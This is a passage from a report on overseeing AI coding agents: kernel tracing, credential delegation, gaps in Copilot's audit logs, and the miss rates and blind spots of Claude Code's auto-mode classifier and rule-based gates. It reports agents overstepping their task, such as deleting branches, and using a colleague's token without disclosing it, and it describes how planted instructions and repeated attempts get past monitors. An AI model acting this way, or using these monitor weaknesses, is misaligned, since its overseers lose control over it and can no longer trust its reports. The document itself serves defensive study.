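Some effects are unwelcome whatever the task, so a tool can catch them without any information about the request. For example, the kernel rule that killed a program in Toyoda and colleagues' tests did not depend on the model's reasons. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token. A content rule can find such tokens because they begin with a recognisable prefix. However, the upload went to an internal cluster, so a company that inspects only traffic leaving its network would have missed it.

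Data-loss prevention can also restrict what an assistant reads. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) describes how it blocks Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, from using certain content. Administrators can now add a link to the error message so that users can find out which company rule applies. The block works even if the user is allowed to open the document, so it is one of the few conventional controls that separate what a person may read from what an assistant may process.

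A confidentiality label works only if the assistant applies it everywhere. In January 2026, Microsoft identified a bug that let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that this bypassed data-loss prevention policies as well as the labels. In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that its data protection policies "remained intact" and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. These accounts can both be true if the policies stayed in place but Copilot didn't apply them in those two folders. Microsoft's defence concerns what users were authorised to see, but customers had used the labels to set a narrower limit on Copilot.

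Fixed rules are also useful for detecting changes to an agent's own settings. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), which examines Microsoft's tool for building agents, recommends monitoring logs for changes to an agent's authentication or conversation logging. Such changes are rare and seldom part of an agent's normal work, so rules that flag them cause far fewer false alarms than rules that flag individual tool calls.

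These examples show that conventional tools can stop or reveal particular effects. They don't include a detection rate for agents, and all of them involve effects that someone could describe in advance.

### Joining the model's words to the machine's events

An analyst needs both the request and the effect to judge an action that nobody described in advance. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), some of whom later built ActPlane, combined the two in *AgentSight* by recording the model's traffic and the kernel's events on the same machine. It runs outside the harness, so a company can use it without changing the harness's code. It relies on eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small verified programs inside the kernel.

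The harness encrypts its traffic with the model provider, so AgentSight captures prompts and replies by attaching probes to the encryption library, where the text is still readable. Other probes record program starts, file operations and network connections. A filter keeps only the records from the agent's process tree, which removes most of the noise in kernel records.

AgentSight then links the model's replies to the events using three clues:

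- **Process lineage:** the event comes from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- **Timing:** the event occurs within a short window after a reply, between 100 and 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments:** a file name, web address or command from the reply reappears in the event.

In the parser task, all three would link the model's reply to the start of the test script. The upload might come a minute later and go to an address that appears only in the script, in which case only lineage would link it to the reply. Lineage should be enough while the script remains in the agent's process tree. A scheduled job runs outside the tree, so neither lineage nor timing would link it to the reply.

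In a second stage, another language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, reviews the joined record and returns a written assessment with a confidence score. This review runs alongside the agent's work, so AgentSight can report a bad action but does not block it.

Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown with Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without:

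| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The paper's claim of a slowdown of less than 3% refers to the average, 2.9%. The third-of-a-second difference in compiling may be chance, since there were only three runs and no measure of how much they varied. But the results suggest that recording slows work little enough for everyday use. The second model adds its own delay and cost, which Zheng and colleagues call a key challenge but do not quantify.

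The researchers then tried AgentSight on three cases. In one, planted text led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model gave the record a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. In another, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the last case, six coding agents worked on one project. The researchers found from 3,153 merged events that some agents were waiting for each other and retrying because of locked files.

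These cases show that the joined record contains enough information to explain some failures, but not how often the second model would be right. The researchers chose cases in which something had gone wrong and did not report how many alarms that model would raise on ordinary work, the number that mattered most in the arithmetic above. They also did not run a conventional tool on the first case, though an ordinary endpoint or network rule might catch a system file being sent to an unfamiliar server.

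The linking is less certain than parts of the paper suggest. The design section claims to establish causes "definitively", but the implementation section describes the linking as heuristic. An unrelated command that runs just after a reply could pass the timing test. The record that the second model reads may also contain the planted text that misled the agent, and the paper does not test whether that text can mislead the second model too.

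AgentSight has to run on the same machine as the harness, so a customer could not use it with a harness hosted by a provider. It collects every prompt and reply in readable form, including any personal or confidential material the agent handled. OpenAI advises keeping references and decision records and storing as little of the content as possible, because prompts and context can themselves create privacy obligations.

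### Three kinds of credential, three names in the log

AgentSight can link an upload to a model's reply, but the storage service keeps its own log, which records the name attached to the credential. Surapani and colleagues note that the user who requests a task, the actor that chooses an action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. A typical log entry has a single field for the first three.

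| Credential the agent uses | Name in the service's log | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own token | The developer | Whether the developer or an agent acted |
| A shared service account | The service account | Who asked, and often which agent acted |
| The agent's own identity | The agent | On whose behalf it acted |
| The agent's identity with a record of delegation | The agent and the developer | What the developer had asked for |

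Giving an agent a developer's token is the easiest arrangement to set up, because the agent uses the access the developer already has. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), services often log an agent's call in the same way as an action the user took directly. If Maria's agent deletes a colleague's branch, the code host records that Maria deleted it. If she says she didn't, the entry can't show whether she is right. The harness log could, if it still exists, but on a laptop it may be in a folder that Maria can edit.

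The name recorded for an action may belong to someone who had nothing to do with the task. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a constructed example in which an agent's own access fails and it opens a pull request with a colleague's personal token, so the pull request carries the colleague's name. The agent tells the user about the pull request but not whose token it used, so both the log and the user's understanding are wrong.

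An agent that serves several people and saves notes for later can also use the wrong person's login. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies agents with a shared memory that holds logins from 99 simulated users. It divides the risk into three rates: how often another user's login reaches the prompt, how often the agent then uses it, and how often that use changes something in the other user's account. Multiplying them gives the rate of harm. With invented rates of 50%, 20% and 50%, 5% of tasks would change the wrong account. The agent usually knows whom it is serving when it saves a login, so its designers can choose to have it record the owner's name as well. Without the name, neither the agent nor an investigator can tell from the note whose login it is.

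**A shared service account.** A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. If the marketing team's agent uses one, the customer database records that the account read certain customers' details, but doesn't record John's name. To find him, an analyst has to look for a harness session active at that moment. If three people were using the agent then, the timing only narrows the search to those three. If several agents share the account, the analyst first has to find out which one made the query. The entry is less misleading than one in the developer's name, which points to the wrong person, but it may be no more help in finding the right one.

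OpenAI recommends giving each agent an identity separate from those of employees. It treats this identity as a combination of facts, including the agent's software, the running process, the task and the session. A separate identity lets a security team set a baseline of normal activity for the agent and withdraw its access without locking out a person. If several people use the agent, though, the team can't tell from its name alone who made a request.

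A delegated credential names both. One common format is a JSON Web Token, a small signed message that a service can verify. The developer is the subject, and a field called `act`, for actor, identifies the agent:

```json
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-17" },
  "aud": "code-host",
  "scope": "repository:write"
}
```

The code host can now record that coding-agent-17 deleted the branch on Maria's behalf, but only if it logs both fields. A service that checks the signature and then logs only the subject produces the same entry as before.

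### When agents delegate to agents

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent, which may use a tool that calls a third. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building governance rules into agent systems, says each log entry should then record who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, with which tool, under whose authority and against which rules. A summary such as "the agent decided" omits most of this. *SARC* also limits each sub-agent to the authority that every link in the chain has when it acts. If Maria can write to twelve repositories and her agent to three of them, a sub-agent can write to at most those three, and to none once Maria's access ends.

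*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes how an investigator could use such records. Each action carries an identifier for the delegation it belongs to, so the investigator can run one query to list every resource touched under Maria's request, including by sub-agents, and another to check whether anything left the company as a result. Without the identifier, the investigator has to guess which events belong together from how close they are in time.

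The paper also notes that a record can correctly show that an agent acted under Maria's delegation even if instructions planted in a document caused the action. Maria's name shows whose authority the agent used, but it doesn't show that she intended the result. A company that disciplines people based on the name alone will sometimes punish the victim of an attack.

There is little research on this part of the problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review published in July 2026, placed only two papers in its category for identity and credential delegation. One adds agent-specific credentials to existing login standards. The other shows formally that one agent with an unverifiable identity undermines verification for every agent after it in the chain. Surapani and colleagues also found few documented deployments in which every consequential action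 is reliably traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards.

### Tokens tied to a task

Even a log entry with both names does not record what Maria asked for. OpenAI proposes to address this with a task token. When Maria asks for the bug fix, the system creates a task and a token that ties the task to her, the running agent and a permitted purpose. The agent's client exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action. Here, one credential might allow the agent to read the repository and another to open a draft pull request.

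The exchange lets the service that issues credentials check a request before the agent reaches the resource. If the agent asks for a credential to delete branches, the service can compare the request with the task's purpose and refuse. If every credential and log entry includes the task's identifier, an analyst who finds a deleted branch can look up the bug-fix request behind it and notice that the deletion does not fit the request.

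How much a task token helps depends on how finely the receiving service divides its permissions. If the code host has a single permission for all writing, the credential for pushing a fix may also allow the deletion. The token then can't prevent the deletion, but it still makes the deletion easier to recognise later. If the test script uses its own storage credential, the token neither limits the upload nor helps trace it, because the storage service would log the script's credential without the task or Maria's name.

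Short credential lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen credential but complicate incident response. Stopping a task may leave a credential valid in another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. OpenAI therefore treats stopping tasks and revoking credentials as separate operations and advises responders to verify both. It also recommends recording the request, the decision and the result, so that a reader can distinguish an attempt that a control blocked from one that succeeded.

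### Work on standards

A company that uses agents, tools and services from different suppliers needs all of them to pass on the same identifiers. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common approach at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. According to its abstract (IETF, 2026), the draft applies existing work on identities for running programs and OAuth 2.0, a widely used family of standards for delegated access. It defines no new protocol, but identifies gaps for later standards to fill. Kasselman and colleagues include employees of AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity, whose products would have to implement the result.

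OpenAI's August 2026 guide describes the draft as an individual proposal. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted it and replaced it with its own draft, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which isn't yet a standard and may still change substantially.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper published in February for its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds worked examples from commercial products. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on identifying and authorising agents, on auditing, and on non-repudiation, meaning evidence that prevents a party from later denying what it did. The paper drew more than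 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which still describes the demonstration project as planned. The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and now takes feedback on a rolling basis.

A company can already use the standards that the IETF draft builds on. But it can't yet ask suppliers to comply with a finished standard for agents, so it has to check for itself which identifiers each product passes on and records.

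### Missing entries in Microsoft's audit logs

An audit log can have all the right fields but no data in them. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving the usual trace in the log. He was testing a product that depended on the log and was not looking for a vulnerability.

When Copilot accesses a file on a user's behalf, the audit log normally records this in a special entry for Copilot interactions. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman considers this correct, because an ordinary file-access entry would suggest that the user had opened the file directly. However, an investigator who searches only for ordinary file-access entries will miss the files that Copilot accessed.

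In the faulty cases, the reference to the file was missing. Pistachio describes the log as empty. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports more specifically that the audit event did not record the file's name. On that account, an investigator could have found that someone used Copilot but not which document it read. A company trying to find out who had seen a confidential report would have had no reason to connect that person with the report.

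Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once. By his account, Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, while Microsoft's system still listed the report as being reproduced. Microsoft later told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August and he could publish the next day. It rated the vulnerability "important", one level below "critical", and declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier that lets security teams track a vulnerability. It also told him it had no plans to notify customers.

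According to Korman, Microsoft's reasons were that customers didn't have to install anything and that the rating was below its threshold for a CVE. Microsoft's fix does not restore old entries, though, and a customer with legal duties to track access needs to know that some may be missing. The first reason makes sense only for a flaw that an update fully remedies. heise online's *AI assistant* adds that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already pointed out the logging errors at a security conference in August 2024, a year before the fix. The number of incomplete entries remains unknown.

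After the fix, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document and found the file's details in the audit record and the full response in a separate compliance record. One successful test by an outside party is reassuring, but it can't establish that the audit log is complete. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says Microsoft designed the main audit log to hold only metadata, so it leaves out the conversation, and an analyst who wants the prompt has to get it with a different tool. Even a complete audit entry therefore shows which file Copilot read and for whom, but not what the person asked.

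Datadog Security Labs found a different gap in the same month as the fix. From at least 29 August 2025, Copilot Studio did not log four administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged: changing an agent's authentication, changing the logging of its conversations, sharing it and publishing it. Datadog's recommended detection rules would have had no events to match. If someone opened an agent to anonymous users, those users' conversations would not have produced the usual interaction records either, since those records require a signed-in user.

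Microsoft also rated this problem "important" and restored the logging by early October. Datadog confirmed the fix, but in November it found that two of the four events were missing again. One of them later reappeared, but only intermittently. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

Datadog's researchers created an agent, performed each documented action themselves, waited 24 hours and searched the log for the matching entries. A company can do the same with its own agents, using a file or branch that nobody needs. Two of the events disappeared from the log again after a confirmed fix, so the company would have to repeat the test regularly.

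## Approving each action as it happens: people, classifiers and fixed rules

An audit log can at best record what an agent has already done. To stop an out-of-scope action, a person or a program has to judge it before it takes effect. They consider the task and the proposed action, then allow the action, refuse it or ask someone. They can make a mistake by allowing an action outside the task's scope (a miss) or refusing one inside it (a false alarm). Asking prevents both mistakes only if the person asked answers correctly, and it always takes time.

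A company can leave the decision to approve an action to the agent's user, to a classifier (here, a language model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) or to fixed rules. Each one's error rates apply only to the actions that reach it.

### What people stop

Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's auto mode, which uses a classifier instead of the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

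Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the total stopped from 937 commands to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

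Testers also became less vigilant as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and wanted to make the change that the study supported. The testers weren't working in their own codebases and had nothing of their own to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, which may have made some more careful. The article doesn't list the commands or report how often the testers and the classifier refused harmless ones in this study, and refusing every command would have scored 100%. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier for a classifier to judge than commands whose danger depends on what the user agreed to.

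In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. The tester study and users' settings are better evidence. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either run Claude Code with permission checks off or told it to stop asking about a shell command. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they may do so because they dislike the approach, so this doesn't show that they notice danger more often in plans.

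A simple calculation shows when a question is worth asking. Suppose an action has probability *p* of being outside the task and would then cause a loss *H*, an interruption costs *C*, and the person stops a share *d* of bad actions. Compared with allowing the action, asking pays if

*d* × *p* × *H* > *C*

A careful reviewer who stops 90% of bad actions has a *d* of 0.9. The testers' *d* was 0.136, so the expected loss *p* × *H* has to be 6.6 times as high to justify the same interruption. After 50 prompts, their *d* was 0.05, and the expected loss has to be 18 times as high. A harness that requests approval for every action therefore makes its later requests less useful.

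Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also leaves out every session that Anthropic's systems didn't flag.

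### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a further check. Anthropic also exempts edits to files inside the project folder, because users can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests, external tools and most other actions go to the classifier.

The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published its design, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might sway the verdict, and the results of tool calls, because any planted instructions would arrive in them. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier was worse at recognising overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users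 had clearly asked for.

The decision takes one or two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the same model receives the same input again and reasons through the case before answering. Anthropic's results from March 2026 show what each stage contributes:

| Test set and error | First stage alone | Both stages |
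|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms on the real tool calls from about 850 to 40, but it also allowed about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

Seventeen per cent of 52 is nine actions, and so few cases leave a wide range of plausible rates. For an observed share *p* among *n* cases, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval, with *z* = 1.96:

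(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, this is 0.196 ± 0.102, or roughly 9% to 30%.

The interval accounts only for chance variation. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this set, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases. Most of the misses it examined were the misjudgements of consent described earlier, and it found no change to the instructions that would fix them without doing more harm than good.

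After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if nobody is available. The classifier also checks the handover when an agent delegates work to a subagent, because inside the subagent the delegating agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, and anything it requests would look authorised.

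Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. By August, Anthropic had since given the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public or contains uncommitted work. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

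In another outside test, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The test's results for OpenAI's Codex are clearer evidence that an automatic reviewer can help. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% in Codex's Auto-review mode, which OpenAI has since updated.

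Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan. A project's own settings file can't switch auto mode on, which is sensible because an agent may be able to edit that file. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. At the feature's launch, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous.

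### A test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they might match, and whether they concerned development or production systems. For each request, a mechanical policy determined which targets the user had authorised. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covers only the user's own job under that number.

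Claude Code ran the requests in auto mode with Sonnet 4.6 and attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 edits to project files, exempt from the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

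One of the two main causes of the gap between the 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% is that auto mode exempts edits inside the project folder. Excluding those edits lowers the miss rate from 81% to 70%, so the exemption accounts for about 11 of the 64 percentage points.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the mix of tasks. Anthropic's 52 cases were accidental oversteps in everyday work, and some, such as a forced overwrite of shared code, look dangerous whatever the request was. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, so a command to cancel the wrong job may differ from the right one by a few characters. They describe their result as a stress test and say it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure.

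The exemption may matter less in practice than in this test, where a file in the project folder stood in for cloud storage. Most companies keep stored objects on another system, and deleting them takes a command or tool call that the classifier would judge. The exemption is a more realistic problem where project files control live systems, as server configuration files often do. Excluding the storage tasks, the classifier still missed 35 of the 56 unsafe actions it judged.

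The classifier blocked more actions, both safe and unsafe, when the stakes were higher. It wrongly blocked 9.2% of safe actions on development systems and 34.8% on production systems, while its overall miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Ji and colleagues also suggest that the classifier reacts to the number of targets instead of checking whether the user authorised each one. The miss rate was 94.4% for requests that named a single target and 77.6% for the broadest requests. They say the confidence intervals for these two rates don't overlap, but the published intervals do (83.3–100% and 65.6–88.9%), and the trend is weaker within each kind of task.

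Claude Code completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 without any permission checks. The study covers one model, one run per request and the classifier as it was in April 2026. Claude Opus judged the actions, and a person who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44.

The miss rate a company should expect depends on how its users phrase requests and how similar the possible targets are. If a fifth of its out-of-scope actions resembled those the classifier judged in Ji and colleagues' study, and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the classifier would miss about 28% of them.

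### What the decider has to know

Some of these errors come from missing information. When a user says "cancel my job", the agent may look up a list that shows who owns each job, but auto mode doesn't pass that list to the classifier. Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) prove a general version of the problem in *CAGE*. Suppose a tool could return either of two results, and a proposed action is safe after one and unsafe after the other. A decider that doesn't receive the result must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them, even if it uses a better model.

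Passing on everything would also pass on the planted instructions that Anthropic wanted to keep out. A compromise is to supply selected facts from a trusted source, as Anthropic now does with the status of a repository. CAGE takes this approach for structured records. Its gate receives checked fields, such as a score and its source, but no free text.

Even checked fields may be out of date or mislabelled. In the paper's example, an agent proposes to approve a payment with a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check, where the limit is 0.60. The score may have drifted by up to 0.10, and it may really come from a sanctions screen, where the limit is 0.52. Either error alone would leave the score below the limit (0.56 against 0.60, or 0.46 against 0.52), but both together could put it above the limit, at 0.56 against 0.52. CAGE tests every combination within the stated margins and refers this payment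 to a person. The guarantee depends on those margins. In the paper's tests, the share of wrongly allowed actions rose from 1.8% to 7.1% as the data grew older.

A decider must have the right facts and use them. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether models use them in 50 scenarios, each with four authorisation contexts for the same operation. A model that reacts only to how dangerous an operation looks can't distinguish those contexts. PolicyGuard, one of the models tested, gave an invalid answer on 67 of 160 inputs, so a harness also needs a rule for handling invalid answers.

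### Fixed rules and their limits

*Progent* (2025) checks tool calls against rules that an ordinary program can evaluate. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A rule can also include a fallback for calls it blocks. Written in plain words instead of Progent's notation, a rule for cleaning up branches might be:

```text
forbid    delete_branch(name, location)
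if        location is "remote"
and       name does not start with "agent/"
fallback  ask the user
```

The rule applies only if both conditions hold. Both hold when the agent tries to delete the remote branch `parser-old`, so the user gets a question. The rule doesn't block the agent from deleting a local copy of `parser-old`, which fails the first condition, or the remote branch `agent/parser-fix`, which fails the second.

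The user gets the question even after asking for `parser-old` to be deleted, when the question is unnecessary. The rule relies on a tool with separate arguments for the name and the location. In a general shell tool, both would be within a line of text.

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) sets a theoretical limit on what a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and can intervene only by stopping the program. The monitor must base each decision on the steps so far, so it can enforce a policy only if every violation happens at a definite step, after which nothing the program does could make the run acceptable again. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property.

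| Policy for an agent | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the agent? |
|---|---|
| Never push to the main branch | Yes, because the push is the violation |
| Run the tests before committing | Yes, if the monitor remembers whether the tests ran |
| Eventually tell the user about every deletion | No, because the agent might still do so later |
| Reveal nothing about customers through the choice of messages | No, because this depends on what the agent would have sent given other data |

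A monitor can still block more than the policy requires, for example by forbidding all messages after the agent has read customer data. The limit applies to both classifiers and fixed rules because it depends on what the monitor can observe and do. Task scope is mostly enforceable, since deleting the wrong branch, for example, is a violation the moment it happens, but the theorem takes the policy as given.

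As part of their work on ActPlane, a kernel-level control, Zheng and colleagues examined how precisely developers state their policies. They collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents and split them into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 were policies that told an agent what to do or not to do.

| What a check would have to examine | Share of policies | Example |
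|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of files | 38% | Prefer one programming keyword over another |
| A single event | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

The last three rows make up the 83% of policies that software could check from the system's activity. Only 26.4% of those, or about 22% of all policies, contained every command and path that a rule would need. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, for example whether the user had given approval. Developers write these files before anyone makes a request, so the files can't contain most of what a request authorises, and the low share doesn't show that task scope rarely matters.

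ActPlane uses an agent to fill in the missing details. Zheng and colleagues had one translate the 607 policies that the operating system could enforce into rules, for about three cents each. The kernel then applies the rules, and the working agent can't weaken any that were in place before it started. A rule can cover several events, for example by blocking a commit unless the tests have passed since the code last changed.

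The researchers then compared five controls on 190 recorded sequences of agent work, of which 114 broke a rule and 76 complied. They counted a result as correct if the agent corrected a violation, or if a compliant run continued undisturbed. Four of the controls bear on the choice between a model and fixed rules:

| Control | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant runs undisturbed, of 76 | Correct overall |
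|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Fixed text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane with explanations | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

A control that allowed everything would score 40%. The language model and the fixed patterns did about equally well in the same position, so this comparison gives little reason to prefer either. ActPlane gained most on violations inside scripts and other programs. Checks on tool calls don't cover these violations, and the researchers deliberately included them. Telling the agent which rule it had broken also made a large difference.

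ActPlane's fixed rules still disturbed 18 of the 76 compliant runs, 17 of them because a rule was too broad. The same engine without explanations disturbed only one, and the paper gives no reason for the difference.

The 74% often quoted for ActPlane comes from a different test, with 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those (74%). It also stepped in on about 41 (16%) of the tasks that had been safe without it. Each task asked for something that required an unsafe side effect, and a model wrote the rules after reading the task description, which therefore often pointed to the danger. The rule-writer would have no such clue when an agent oversteps an innocent request, as in the branch deletion.

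Enforcing the rules adds little running time. With 32 rules loaded, replayed agent work took 1.9% longer. The slowdown reached 8.4% when compiling the Linux kernel, a much heavier job. No rule was triggered in these measurements.

### Can one probabilistic system guard another?

Zheng and colleagues argue that a harness needs deterministic enforcement because models are not certain to follow instructions, and a model that guards another has the same weakness. Anthropic responds that an imperfect classifier can still make agents substantially safer than having none.

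The best argument for fixed rules is that agents may attempt a refused action again. A fixed rule that refuses an action once will refuse the same action every time. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions would let at least one of three independent attempts through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts resemble one another, so the increase is probably smaller, and auto mode's limit of three refusals in a row prevents it from growing much further. But agents do repeat refused actions. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a small test of four coding agents, a fixed gate refused one agent's attempts at the same forbidden operation seven times in a single task. Without the gate, agents crossed a boundary in only 4 of 60 runs, so the test can't show how much harm the gate prevented, and the paper draws no conclusion.

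An agent and its guard may also share blind spots, especially if they run on the same model, as they appear to have done in Ji and colleagues' test. A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. When *Parallax* (2026) ran a classifier on every type of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier had labelled 14 of those 18 as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. It was trained on planted instructions, which look different from ordinary tool calls. The system's fixed rules blocked none of the 50.

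A probabilistic guard can be useful despite its errors, as long as they are rare and reasonably independent of the agent's. If an agent attempts an out-of-scope action once in 1,000 actions and the guard misses 17% of those attempts, fewer than two out-of-scope actions get through per 10,000 actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the guard's input partly to keep the guard's errors independent of the agent's. The calculation doesn't hold against an attacker, who can look for inputs that mislead both the agent and the guard.

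Fixed rules can also involve probabilistic judgement. A language model wrote ActPlane's rules, and some were too broad. Because the model makes its judgement before the work starts, a person can read and correct the rule, but the rule can't take account of what the user says later. Without a classifier, the decision would often go to a person who approves nearly everything, or to nobody.

Fixed rules work better for effects that no user should be able to authorise, because the user's request doesn't change the decision. They are poorly suited to deleting a branch, because a rule that ignores the request can only block the deletion or require approval, and people become less careful when they are asked often. A classifier can use what the user said, although Ji and colleagues found that it often does so badly.

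Auto mode combines the two approaches, since most of a user's own permission rules apply before the classifier runs. Anthropic has also added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company. But the classifier has to recognise that an action would leak a secret, and in March it missed 5.7% of the synthetic leaks. If a company can't accept that rate, it needs a limit that doesn't depend on recognising leaks, such as a network filter.

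## How often agents act outside their task, and how it comes to light

How much a check's error rate matters depends on how often agents act outside their task. If an agent does so in one task in ten, a check that misses 17% of such cases will miss about one in every 59 tasks. If an agent does so in one task in 100,000, the same check will miss about one in every 590,000 tasks. We can't tell from published figures on agents in companies which rate is closer to the truth.

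### What a count needs

To calculate what share of an agent's actions fall outside its task, a company needs a definition of the task's scope, a record of what the agent did, and a count of all its actions.

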